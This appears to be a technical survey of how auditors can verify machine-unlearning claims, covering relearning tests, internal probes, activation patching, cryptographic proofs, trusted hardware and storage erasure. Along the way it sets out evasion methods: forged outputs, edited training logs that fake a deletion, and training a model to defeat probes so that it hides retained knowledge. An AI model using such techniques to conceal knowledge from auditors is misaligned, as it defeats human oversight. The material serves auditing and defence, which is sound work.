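| Reference model | It learns slowly; if it learns quickly, the test is teaching the answers |
| The unlearned model, on the removed subject | It learns no faster than the reference model, if the removal claim is true |
| The unlearned model, on a harmless new subject | It learns normally; otherwise it may only be resisting all training |

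The auditor should try a range of fine-tuning settings, choose among them using one set of questions, and report the result on another set, so that a lucky score is less likely to mislead. This takes far more resources than just testing the model with questions. The reference model is the hardest part to obtain, particularly for a subject such as virology.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

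O'Brien and colleagues built something close to a reference model for dangerous biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, one on the full collection of text and others on versions without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version, used in the final stage, passed the flagged documents to a second program that judged their content. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

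The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. Throughout, the filtered models had much less of the dangerous knowledge than the model trained on unfiltered data. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Batch sizes and models differ between studies, so the step counts aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain.

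Harmless fine-tuning gave an even clearer contrast. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions unchanged, but it quickly undid representation rerouting in a model trained on the full collection. Because the articles contained little about biological threats, the unfiltered model must still have had the knowledge, which is what a relearning test is designed to detect.

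O'Brien and colleagues also tried to keep the question-writing tricks from distorting their scores. They set aside about 400 of the biology questions because other models could guess the answers without seeing the question. They also ran a version of the exam in which the model never sees the options side by side. One technique, which alters a model's internal activity, seemed surprisingly good at drawing knowledge out of the filtered models on the multiple-choice version, but it failed when the options weren't shown together. They suspect the technique had taught the models how to take the test, a problem Feng and colleagues warn about.

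This is good evidence that leaving knowledge out of the training data works better than removing it afterwards, but a developer with an existing model would have to train a new one. The experiments also used small models, and the unfiltered one got only about half of WMDP's biology questions right, so the results don't show whether a much larger model would work out the missing facts from the remaining data.

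The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Adding representation rerouting to the filtering mostly prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may not add much. Even so, a developer who has filtered the training data can claim that the model never learned the material, but can't claim that the model would be unable to use it if connected to a search engine.

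### Unlearning that lasts longer

Training a new model is expensive, so researchers are still trying to make unlearning more durable. Two of the 2026 methods are based on similar explanations of why unlearning fails. According to *RepSelect* (2026), most methods change internal patterns that the forget set shares with the retain set. Further training restores these patterns, and changing them also damages other abilities. Chen and colleagues reason that fine-tuning can change a weight only if the fine-tuning data uses it. Changes to weights that only the forgotten material uses should therefore survive fine-tuning on harmless data, although the protection weakens if someone trains on the forgotten material itself.

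*RepSelect* lowers the probability of the removed answers, measured after relearning, by 4 to 40 times as much as five widely used methods do. The tests covered three model families and five datasets, on subjects that included biological hazards, real people and abusive behaviour. These ratios aren't enough to tell how likely the removed answers still are, because a fourfold improvement could mean lowering their probability by four percentage points instead of one.

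Of the unlearned models, the FRP model recovered the least in all eight settings that Chen and colleagues counted as effective tests. However, FRP also lowered the general-ability score on TOFU from about 0.59 to 0.41. On the 14-billion-parameter model, FRP cut the cybersecurity score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and harmless fine-tuning didn't raise it again. The model's MMLU score also fell, from 78.8% to 66.8%. But a cybersecurity score of 42.9% is still far above the 25% that guessing would give, so the model had kept much of its knowledge of the subject even before the fine-tuning.

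Two other methods have been compared directly with a reference model. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how the training algorithm updates the weights, and its best version stayed close to the reference model throughout a relearning test that used a tenth of the forget set. This is probably the most encouraging of the 2026 results, because it uses the right standard of comparison. Tests at a range of strengths would make it more convincing, because NPO also looked close to the reference model after a single pass in Chen's experiment. A model unlearned with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) relearned TOFU's fictional authors more slowly than models unlearned with older methods, but still faster than a model retrained without them.

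Good scores on standard unlearning benchmarks are a poor guide to whether knowledge will return after fine-tuning. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) report a method that beat its rivals on most of these benchmarks and held up well against rephrased questions and jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models once on TOFU's forget set. BLADE's overall score, which combines forgetting with general ability, fell by 69% on average, compared with 61% for its main rival. Some of that drop may reflect new learning, since the training data contained the answers. New learning is unlikely to explain most of it, because a single pass over the forget set barely changed the reference model in Chen's experiments.

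## Comparing a model's internals before and after removal

Nearly all the tests so far rely on a model's outputs, even those that retrain the model first. When the model runs on the claimant's computers, the claimant controls those outputs and can change them without changing the knowledge stored in the model. An auditor with more access can examine the activity inside the model that produces the outputs.

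A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a representation of the input, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer turns the final representation into an answer. If a photograph produces the same representations after removal as it did before, the network still computes the information it used to recognise the photograph, even if its answer has changed.

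### Forged answers

Zhou and colleagues measured how often forged answers pass three checks that rely on outputs: accuracy on the forget set, a strong form of membership inference, and TAPE's before-and-after comparison. Although the internal representations were unchanged, the checks accepted 97.0% of forgeries when the company claimed to have removed a whole class of pictures, and 97.7% when it claimed to have removed individually chosen pictures.

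A cleverer statistic wouldn't solve this, because every such statistic uses the same answers. Suppose that, on any one question, the probabilities of the forged and genuine answers differ by at most *ε*. (Formally, *ε* is the total variation distance between them.) After *T* questions, the gap between an auditor's chance of accepting an honest company and her chance of accepting a forger is at most

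1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*

If *ε* is 0.001, a hundred questions give a gap of at most 9.5 percentage points. If the forged answers match the genuine ones perfectly, the gap is zero however many questions she asks.

Output tests can also mislead when nobody is cheating. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) tried a procedure that left all of an image network's intermediate features intact. It took 6.2 seconds, while five published unlearning methods took 30 to 60 times as long, and it beat all five on a membership inference test. A developer who chose a method by that test would have picked the one that removed the least.

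### A verifier that compares two models

Zhou and colleagues built a verifier that compares the original model with the one the company submits:

1. Take the forget set and an equal number of retained examples. If the company removed individual pictures, choose retained pictures from the same classes.
2. Run both models on all of these examples and record the representations.
3. For each example, measure four kinds of change between the two models: which of the network's units are active, which direction the representation points in, which reference pictures have the most similar representations, and how well the example still fits among pictures of its own class.
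4. For each measure, subtract the average change in the retained examples from the average change in the forgotten ones. Any further training moves all the representations a little, and the subtraction cancels the movement that both groups share.
5. Shuffle the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times, and recalculate the four differences each time. This shows how large a difference can arise by luck. Express each real difference in standard deviations of the shuffled ones.
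6. Take the second largest of the four results. Accept the removal only if it is larger than nearly all the second-largest results from the shuffles.

For example, the third measure in step 3 compares a picture's ten nearest neighbours before and after unlearning. If the two sets share six members, they contain 14 different neighbours between them. The overlap is 6/14, or 0.43, so the change is 1 − 0.43, or 0.57.

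Step 6 requires two measures to agree. Suppose the four results are 5.2, 3.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and only 5% of shuffles give a second-largest result above 1.5. The auditor accepts because the second-largest result, 3.1, is above 1.5. If the results had been 5.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.4, she would reject, because one large result isn't enough. Requiring all four measures to agree would be too strict, since unlearning methods disturb a network in different ways.

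The verifier accepted 98.9% of genuine removals of whole classes and 94.9% of genuine removals of individual images. It rejected more than 99% of forgeries of both kinds. The main tests used three sizes of ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, with the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FaceScrub, which contains faces. Nobody has yet shown that the verifier works on language models.

The 94.9% doesn't apply to a single customer's photograph, because each of those requests covered 10% of the pictures. With one forgotten and one retained picture, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so even the clearest difference would arise by chance half the time.

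Zhou and colleagues also tested the verifier on CIFAR-10 with companies that did something other than what they claimed:

| What the company did | Accepted, whole class | Accepted, individual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without leaving anything out | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Removed a quarter of the requested pictures | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| Removed three-quarters of them | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| Removed all of them | 99.6% | 96.1% |
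| Removed the same number of other pictures | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Trained further on the pictures it should have removed | 3.2% | 7.1% |

The verifier is very good at catching a company that removed nothing or removed the wrong data, but it often misses one that removed most of the right data. For example, a company that left out a quarter of a class would usually pass.

A pass also doesn't show that the unlearning method worked. The researchers counted an acceptance as correct whenever the company had run one of six recognised methods on the right data. One of these was SalUn, and the verifier accepted 99.0% of its whole-class removals from CIFAR-10. But when Jeon and colleagues used SalUn to remove a CIFAR-10 class from the same kind of network, the representations of the forgotten pictures still closely resembled the original model's. Representations can change enough to pass the verifier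 and still contain most of the old information.

Zhou and colleagues argue that forging the internal activity would cost a company at least as much as complying, because the company would need a properly unlearned model to imitate. That should deter a company that is trying to save money, but the argument is less convincing for one willing to pay to keep valuable data. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who tried to imitate the internal changes.

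The verifier also assumes that the submitted model is the one customers use. A company could submit a properly unlearned model and keep serving customers the old one. The auditor can compare the live service's answers with the submitted model's, but this comparison is again vulnerable to forged outputs.

Zhou, Fu and Dai (2024) designed an older internal check, *TruVRF*, to catch companies that ignore a removal request, carry out only part of it or remove other data instead. It measures how strongly the model's weights would respond to further training on the forgotten data. They reported over 90% average accuracy for both classes and individual pictures. It rejected about 80% of the newer forgeries involving individual pictures but only 16% of those involving whole classes. Internal checks can therefore miss false removal claims, particularly when part of the measurement still depends on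 the model's output.

### Reading knowledge from the middle layers

For language models, the most direct internal test is a probe, a small program trained to predict a fact from a model's representations. Lynch and colleagues used probes to look for Harry Potter answers inside the model whose knowledge of the books had supposedly been removed.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, trained a separate probe at each layer of several unlearned models. They trained these probes, which answer in words, on some questions from the forget set and tested them on others. One question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The right answer is 2005, but three models, each unlearned with a different method, answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. Probes at a layer shortly before the last one produced 2005 for all three models.

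The mathematics of the last layer explains how a model can hold a fact without showing it. This layer gives every possible next word a score *s*, and the probability of word *i* is

e^(*s_i*) ÷ Σ_*j* e^(*s_j*)

Adding the same number *c* to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e^*c*. Suppose a model records the year of the party along one direction in its representation, and unlearning adjusts the last layer so that moving along this direction changes every word's score by the same amount. The year can no longer affect the answer, but a probe can still find it in the representation. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the amount of information visible in the output can fall to zero while the amount in the representation stays the same. Their proof shows only that this is possible, and the evidence that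 something like it happens comes from the probes.

The new probes recovered much more information from models treated with RMU, an unlearning method, than an earlier kind of probe did. The earlier probe only had to choose among the options of a multiple-choice question, and its poor results made RMU look more successful than the new probes did. Unlearning can spoil the ranking of the four answer letters at one position in the text and still leave enough information to write out the answer.

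A more powerful probe can also learn the answers itself. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) uses only linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, because their simplicity makes this less likely. Each probe in the 2026 study started as a copy of the model's output layer, which has about 131 million weights in the Llama-2-7B model used for the stag-party question. Training such a probe on some questions about a news story could help it answer others about the same story. As in a relearning test, the auditor should therefore train the same kind of probe on a reference model and count only the difference between the two results.

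*What do your logits know?* (2026) adds that probes measure whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model uses it. This distinction matters for claims about what a chatbot tells its users. It matters much less for claims about a model with publicly downloadable weights, because anyone who downloads them can build a probe too.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also train models to defeat such probes. On the question about the stag party, their model answered "2012" and the probe produced "2 Silicon Valley techies". If a developer has used this method, the auditor needs a different kind of probe, because a model passing the probe it was trained against is weak evidence of removal.

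### Moving representations between models

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use the base model instead of a trained probe to interpret representations. They give the same sentence from the forget set to the base model and a second model, copy one layer's representation from the second model into the base model, and check whether the base model can still predict the forgotten words.

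First they copy from a reference model into the base model. The reference model never learned the fact, so the copy makes the right words less probable. Then they copy from the unlearned model and compare the damage:

share erased at a layer = fall in log-probability with the unlearned model ÷ fall with the reference model

If copying from the reference model lowers the log-probability by 2.0 and copying from the unlearned model lowers it by 0.5, unlearning has erased a quarter of what that layer held. The Unlearning Depth Score averages these shares, giving more weight to layers that hold more of the fact. It runs from 0, where nothing has been erased, to 1, where copying from the unlearned model lowers the log-probability as much as copying from the reference. To check the score, the researchers tested a 1-billion-parameter model that had never seen half of the forget set. It scored 0.496,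 close to the expected 0.5.

They then compared 20 measures on 30 models that had trained on the forget set and 30 that hadn't. The table gives the probability that each measure correctly ranks a random pair of models, one from each group, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | What it examines | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | Representations copied into the base model | 0.971 |
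| Truth ratio | Probabilities of right and wrong answers | 0.947 |
| Logit lens | Each layer, read through the model's own output layer | 0.927 |
| Fisher information | How sensitive the weights are to the forgotten text | 0.712 |
| CKA | Overall similarity of the representations | 0.648 |

The truth ratio uses only output probabilities, yet it beat three of the four internal measures. CKA, which measures only how similar two sets of representations are, performed worst. An internal measure is therefore useful only if it tests specifically for the removed knowledge. The truth ratio also has a serious weakness, because it was much less stable when the researchers briefly retrained the models.

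Lee and colleagues invented the measure that performed best in this comparison, and they also ran the comparison. They tested only one small model, which had learned about TOFU's fictional authors through fine-tuning. An independent test on facts a model learned in its original training would be more convincing.

### Why the changes are so easy to reverse

Internal measurements can also help explain why relearning restores so much knowledge. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the directions in which a model's representations change in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. If each representation is a point in space, the points for many different texts form a cloud that is long in a few directions and thin in the rest. The researchers call the long directions dominant components and the thin ones minor components.

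In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning moved the representations mostly along the dominant components. To see whether relearning moved them back, Xiao and colleagues calculated a recovery ratio for each component:

recovery ratio = movement undone by relearning ÷ movement caused by unlearning

For dominant components, the ratio was often above 90%. It was much lower for minor ones.

Their theory, which simplifies how a network learns, predicts this pattern. If *σ*² is the variance of the representations along a component, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant, then

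recovery ratio ≈ 1 − e^(−*cσ*²*T*)

Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. When relearning has undone 95% of the change along the high-variance component, it has undone only about 3% of the change along the low-variance one. An auditor who finds that unlearning changed only the high-variance components should therefore expect the knowledge to return.

Xiao and colleagues used this idea to design an unlearning method that targets the minor components. They tested it on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%. To test relearning, they used Deeb and Roger's method of training the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. In the table, CIR is an existing technique that keeps unlearning from targeting widely shared internal patterns, and MLP Breaking is a method that disrupts the parts of each layer thought to store facts.

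| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score after relearning | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 87% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 76% |
| RMU with CIR, minor components | 31.7% | 43.3% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

The last result is impressive, especially since the model's general knowledge score barely fell. But targeting the minor components made almost no difference to ordinary RMU. It helped much more when combined with CIR, so the choice of components probably explains only part of why unlearning is fragile.

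### How far the model moved

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that a large change in a model's internals usually means something worse than forgetting. After a single unlearning request, representations stayed almost identical to the original model's, and the knowledge came back easily. The researchers then ran 100 requests in a row on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, using gradient ascent with updates of different sizes, and measured how far its representations had moved along the two most dominant components. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%.

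| Size of updates | Accuracy after unlearning | Distance moved | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.8% | 10 | 80.8% |
| Medium | 9.1% | 12 | 80.0% |
| Large | About 0% | 133 | 2.1% |

Judged by accuracy alone, all three models seem to have forgotten a great deal. The distances show which one won't recover, before anybody runs a relearning test. But the third model had stopped working altogether. It had moved almost as far on the data it was supposed to keep as on the data it was supposed to forget, and its accuracy on both was close to zero.

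Xu and colleagues found one case that looked like lasting, targeted removal. A method that changes only selected weights moved the representations of the forget set three times as far as those of the retain set. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5% after relearning. But the relearning data was unrelated to the forget set, and accuracy on the retain set had fallen by 14 points.

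### Telling targeted change from collapse

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure where a change is concentrated. Their main measure uses Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive a model's predictions of some text are to each weight. For weight *θ_i*, it is the average of

(∂*L*/∂*θ_i*)²

over the texts, where *L* is the model's prediction error. TRIAGE calculates this for every weight in its chosen parts of the network, before and after unlearning, and reports the overall difference as a percentage of the original values.

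It does this for three kinds of text: the removed subject, neighbouring material that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. The pattern puts each model in one of four groups:

- **No change:** all three shifts are below 1.5%.
- **General collapse:** the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three-quarters of the larger of the other two.
- **Partly targeted change:** the shift is larger on the removed subject than on neighbouring material.
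- **Mostly collateral change:** the shift on neighbouring material is at least as large.

The table gives an example of each from Llama-3.1-8B, after attempts to remove WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy returned in a relearning test.

| Method | Removed subject | Neighbouring material | General text | Group | Accuracy regained |
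|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | No change | Under 1 point |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | Partly targeted | 27 points |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | Mostly collateral | 30 points |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | General collapse | About 1 point or less |

Of the twelve methods, only RMU fell into the partly targeted group here, and even it affected neighbouring biology and computer security almost as much as the dangerous material.

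Across 11 unlearned versions of this model, those with a larger shift on the removed subject tended to regain more accuracy through relearning (rank correlation 0.65). Versions that hadn't changed had lost almost nothing, so they had almost nothing to regain. Versions that had collapsed couldn't recover. Those in between had suppressed the knowledge, and relearning brought some of it back. The correlation is imprecise because it comes from only 11 versions of one model, but it is a clear reason not to treat a large shift as proof of removal.

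Ataee and Triantafillou warn against this too. A shift could mean that the model has lost the knowledge, hidden it or started to express it differently. A large shift on neighbouring material doesn't prove damage either. A method called DPO produced a 17.82% shift there, but accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell by only 6.6%. TRIAGE is therefore most useful for deciding which models need a relearning test and for spotting a model that resists relearning only because it no longer works.

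The results also varied by model. RMU's change was partly targeted in the Llama models, mostly collateral in Zephyr-7B, and almost absent in Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B was the largest model in the study, with about 32 billion parameters, and the researchers had the resources to run only some of the tests on it. The largest commercial models are much bigger, so an auditor can't assume that the same patterns will hold in them.

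### Traces of unlearning

Unlearning can also leave signs that have little to do with the removed subject. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell whether a model had undergone unlearning. It was right more than 90% of the time, even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and larger models were easier to identify. The classifier can work from a model's written answers, but the signs were especially clear in the internal activity just before the output layer. In a 34-billion-parameter model treated with RMU, an earlier layer showed a shift that didn't always appear in the last one.

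Detecting traces of unlearning could help an auditor catch a company that ignored a removal request, but a trace shows only that someone altered the model. RMU left detectable traces, yet in the tests above, relearning restored most of what it had suppressed. If traces appeared in 90% of models where unlearning worked and 90% of models where it failed, finding one would not change the odds that the knowledge was gone.

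A trace of unlearning can count against a claim of removal. Perfect unlearning would make a model indistinguishable from a reference model, so it would leave no such trace. If a company says it retrained from scratch but the classifier detects unlearning, the auditor should ask why. The absence of a trace is ambiguous, because the company may have retrained properly or done nothing.

Traces also create a privacy problem. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that an attacker may work out what the developer removed even when nobody can retrieve the removed knowledge. If the developer removed a person's name, the attacker learns that this person probably asked to be forgotten.

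### Keeping the old model for the audit

Comparing a model before and after removal requires the old model, which still contains whatever the company promised to remove. Zhou's verifier and TRIAGE both need the old model, and the Unlearning Depth Score needs the old model and a reference model. If the company has already deleted the old model, as a customer might reasonably want, none of these checks is possible.

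The auditor must also be sure that she has the true original model. A company that supplies both models could pass off another model as the original. Recording a cryptographic hash of the weights before anyone requests a removal would prevent a later substitution.

Access to both models is risky. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents a way to extract removed data by comparing a model's output probabilities before and after unlearning, even when the company has retrained from scratch without that data. The old model should therefore stay on a secure computer, where only the auditor can compare it with the new one. After the audit, the company has to delete the old model, and somebody has to verify the deletion.

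## Checking the deletion process and the storage

An auditor can't prove from a model's weights alone that a particular record wasn't used to train it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that training with or without the record can produce the same weights, and concluded that the auditor has to check how the company made the model.

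### How the same weights can have two histories

At each training step, the computer takes a batch of records, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* × (average gradient over the batch)

Here *w*ₜ stands for the weights at step *t*, the gradient is the direction in which a record would change them, and *η* sets the size of the step. Only the average of a batch's gradients affects the weights, and different batches can have nearly the same average. For example, if two records would change a weight by 2 and 6, and two others would change it by 3 and 5, either pair changes it by 4.

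A company that wants to fake a deletion can use this as follows:

1. Keep a log of the original training, with the batch used at each step and the weights that resulted.
2. Find every step whose batch contained the record.
3. Search the remaining data for another batch that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and write it into the log instead.
4. Give the auditor the edited log and the unchanged model.

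If the auditor repeats any step in the log, she gets roughly the weights the company reported. She has to accept small differences, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time.

Larger batches make forgery easier because their averages vary less. Write *σ*² for the total variance of the changes that single records call for. The average over *b* records then has variance *σ*²/*b*, and by Chebyshev's inequality

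Pr(a batch's change is at least *ε* from the mean) ≤ *σ*² / (*bε*²)

If *σ*²/*ε*² is 10, this probability is at most 10% for batches of 100 and 1% for batches of 1,000. Two random batches of 1,000 would then fall within 2*ε* of each other at least 98% of the time.

The argument also applies to many records at once. Thudi and colleagues tested it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, where forged batches of 1,000 pictures reproduced the original steps with an error of about 0.000001. When they took all their replacements from the same 1,000 pictures, a sixtieth of the training set, the error stayed below 0.0001, so in principle the company could claim to have deleted the other 59,000.

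But the proof assumes that the deleted and remaining data are random samples from the same source. If a company says it removed every picture of a seven, pictures of the other digits probably can't reproduce the training steps that taught the network to recognise sevens. The argument is therefore a serious problem for claims about deleting customer records, which resemble one another, but much less of a problem for a claim that a developer removed all virology data.

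Later work also suggests that an auditor with the full log could catch current forgeries. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the results of a training step vary when it is repeated honestly, and found that existing forgeries often left errors several orders of magnitude larger. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, a randomly chosen record is extremely unlikely to be a suitable forgery.

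These results don't help an auditor who has only the finished weights, because she has no steps to repeat. They also don't rule out swapping the record for an identical one from another customer, which leaves no error. The statistical definition of unlearning doesn't help the auditor either, because it compares procedures over many runs and she has a single file.

### Proving that the deletion ran

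*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol in which the company proves each change to its dataset and model. The company publishes cryptographic hashes, called commitments, so that nobody can swap the data later unnoticed. It also produces cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly, which others can check without seeing the data.

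1. The company and its users agree on a training procedure and an unlearning procedure.
2. The company commits to a starting model, an empty list of training records and an empty list of deleted records.
3. When users add data, the company trains on it and publishes new commitments. It proves that it obtained the new model with the agreed procedure and that no deleted record is among the training records.
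4. When a user asks for deletion, the company runs the unlearning procedure and moves her record from the training list to the deleted list. It proves that it did both.
5. The company gives her a short proof that her record is on the deleted list. The proof from step 4 shows that the lists have no record in common, so hers can't be in the training list.
6. Users, or an auditor they trust, check every later update. The deleted list can only grow, so the company can't quietly add her record back.

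Proving step 4 alone wouldn't be enough. A company could run the unlearning procedure correctly on a model that it had trained dishonestly, or delete the record and train on it again the next day.

The protocol is expensive even for tiny models. Eisenhofer and colleagues measured these times on a server with two processors, using 100 training records of ten numbers each:

| Model | Time to prove training | Time to check the proof |
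|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Network with 2 hidden neurons | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Network with 4 hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The largest of these networks has about 50 weights. Large language models have billions.

Proving that ten records had been deleted from a linear regression model took 4 minutes 58 seconds when the deletion was done by retraining, 2 minutes 18 seconds when it was done by subtracting the changes those records originally made, and 53 seconds when it was done by training the model to do worse on them. The quickest proof is the least reassuring because its deletion method is a form of gradient ascent, which left strong traces of deleted photographs in the July 2026 audit. A valid proof shows that the company ran the agreed procedure, but not that the procedure works.

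The protocol also identifies a record by its exact contents and its owner. If the company changes one digit or files the same data under another user's name, the software treats the result as a different record.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *zkUnlearner* that proofs of this kind don't prevent forgery by themselves. A company that chooses its own batches can pick ones that imitate the deleted record, and then truthfully prove that it trained on them. Their system therefore selects the batches with random numbers that the company can't manipulate and others can verify. It also requires the company to test whether any record in a selected batch would change the model in nearly the same way as the deleted one. The system can remove part of a record, such as the faces in a set of photographs, or a whole class of data.

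Rounding errors can also make the model differ from the one the proof describes. When a service processes thousands of deletions one after another, these errors can add up until its model differs noticeably from a retrained one, even though it ran the right procedure every time. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates a guaranteed upper limit on that difference without retraining. If the limit is above a threshold set in advance, the company repairs the model or doesn't release it. The paper's direct comparison with retraining works only for simple final layers on top of a fixed model, so it can't certify a whole language model.

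### Proofs for larger models

Proofs have improved a lot since those first experiments. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews systems that can prove fine-tuning steps on models with billions of parameters. One of them, *VeriLoRA* (2025), takes two to four minutes to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes. Proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would therefore take between one and a half and three days on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation.

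Such a proof is practical for some companies, but it covers only a small add-on to a fixed base model. If the customer's record was in the base model's training data, the proof doesn't show that the record is gone. Proving a two-month training run at a thousandfold overhead would take more than 160 years on the same equipment. More chips would shorten this, but few developers would pay for them.

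Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, also consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model, so they prove something else. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations on 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and checking took less than half a second. (A complete proof would take somewhat longer, because the benchmark left out some parts.)

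This helps against the forged answers that defeated output tests. If the auditor runs a membership inference test this way, the developer can't invent the scores. But it can't show what the model was trained on, and the developer would also have to prove that customers' answers come from the committed model.

All of these methods need planning. Zhou and colleagues note that process evidence is most suitable when a company builds it in before training, because a company that kept no commitments can't create trustworthy ones after a customer complains.

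### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a measurement of the software it loaded. A remote auditor can check that signature, which traces back to the manufacturer, to confirm which program is running. This process is called attestation. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) used Intel chips of this kind to train a small network and remove data from it.

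Large models need GPUs, but most older trusted environments protect only the main processor. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore proposes running a small trusted program on the main processor that gives the heavy computation to an ordinary GPU and recalculates a random sample of the results. Rechecking 300 random results would very probably catch a GPU that falsified 1% of its results, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

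Newer NVIDIA chips extend the protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how they encrypt data travelling between chips and let a remote party verify the whole system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% when answering questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and close to zero with a 70-billion-parameter one. Training across many GPUs may slow down more because it moves much more data between them. Even so, trusted hardware is far closer to practical use on large models than cryptographic proofs are.

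The auditor has to trust the chipmaker. Eisenhofer and colleagues also warn that information can leak through side channels such as timing. Attestation identifies the software but not the data, so to prove that a training run left out a customer's record, the attested program has to hash the dataset it reads and include that hash in its signed report. The auditor then has to check that the dataset with that hash doesn't contain the record.

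### Erasing the storage

Even after a company retrains its model properly, the old weights and the customer's record stay on its drives until it erases them. Deleting a file usually only marks its space as free, and recovery software can often read the contents until new data overwrites them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the current American guidance on erasing storage, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). The previous version (Kissel, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2014) defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". This is the same idea as stating how much retraining an unlearned model should withstand.

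According to Cyber Compliance Watch, a website about security rules, the guidance has three levels. "Clear" means overwriting the storage that users can reach, which stops casual recovery. "Purge" uses stronger techniques that should prevent recovery even by a well-equipped laboratory, and "destroy" means shredding or burning the device. Overwriting is less reliable on solid-state drives than on magnetic disks, because these drives keep spare areas that ordinary software can't reach.

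In the new revision, NIST (2025) replaced most of its own technical instructions with a recommendation to follow IEEE 2883, an industry standard, or another approved specification. An auditor who hears that a company "followed NIST" should therefore ask which level it chose, which standard it followed and what it did to each drive. According to NIST's bulletin on the revision, the guidance now also covers how to establish trust in a vendor's erasure technique. This guidance matters because a drive's built-in software often does the erasing and can report success when the erasure has failed.

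Another way to erase an encrypted drive is to destroy its key, a method NIST calls cryptographic erase. The encrypted data stays on the drive, but nobody can read it without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so trying them all at a trillion a second would take around 10⁵⁷ years. The method takes seconds and is especially useful in a rented data centre, where the company can't shred the drives.

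Destroying the encryption key leaves the data recoverable if someone has a copy of the key. An auditor should ask where the key has ever been stored, including in backups and any outside key-management service. She should also ask whether the drive held data before the company turned encryption on, since destroying the key does nothing to unencrypted data.

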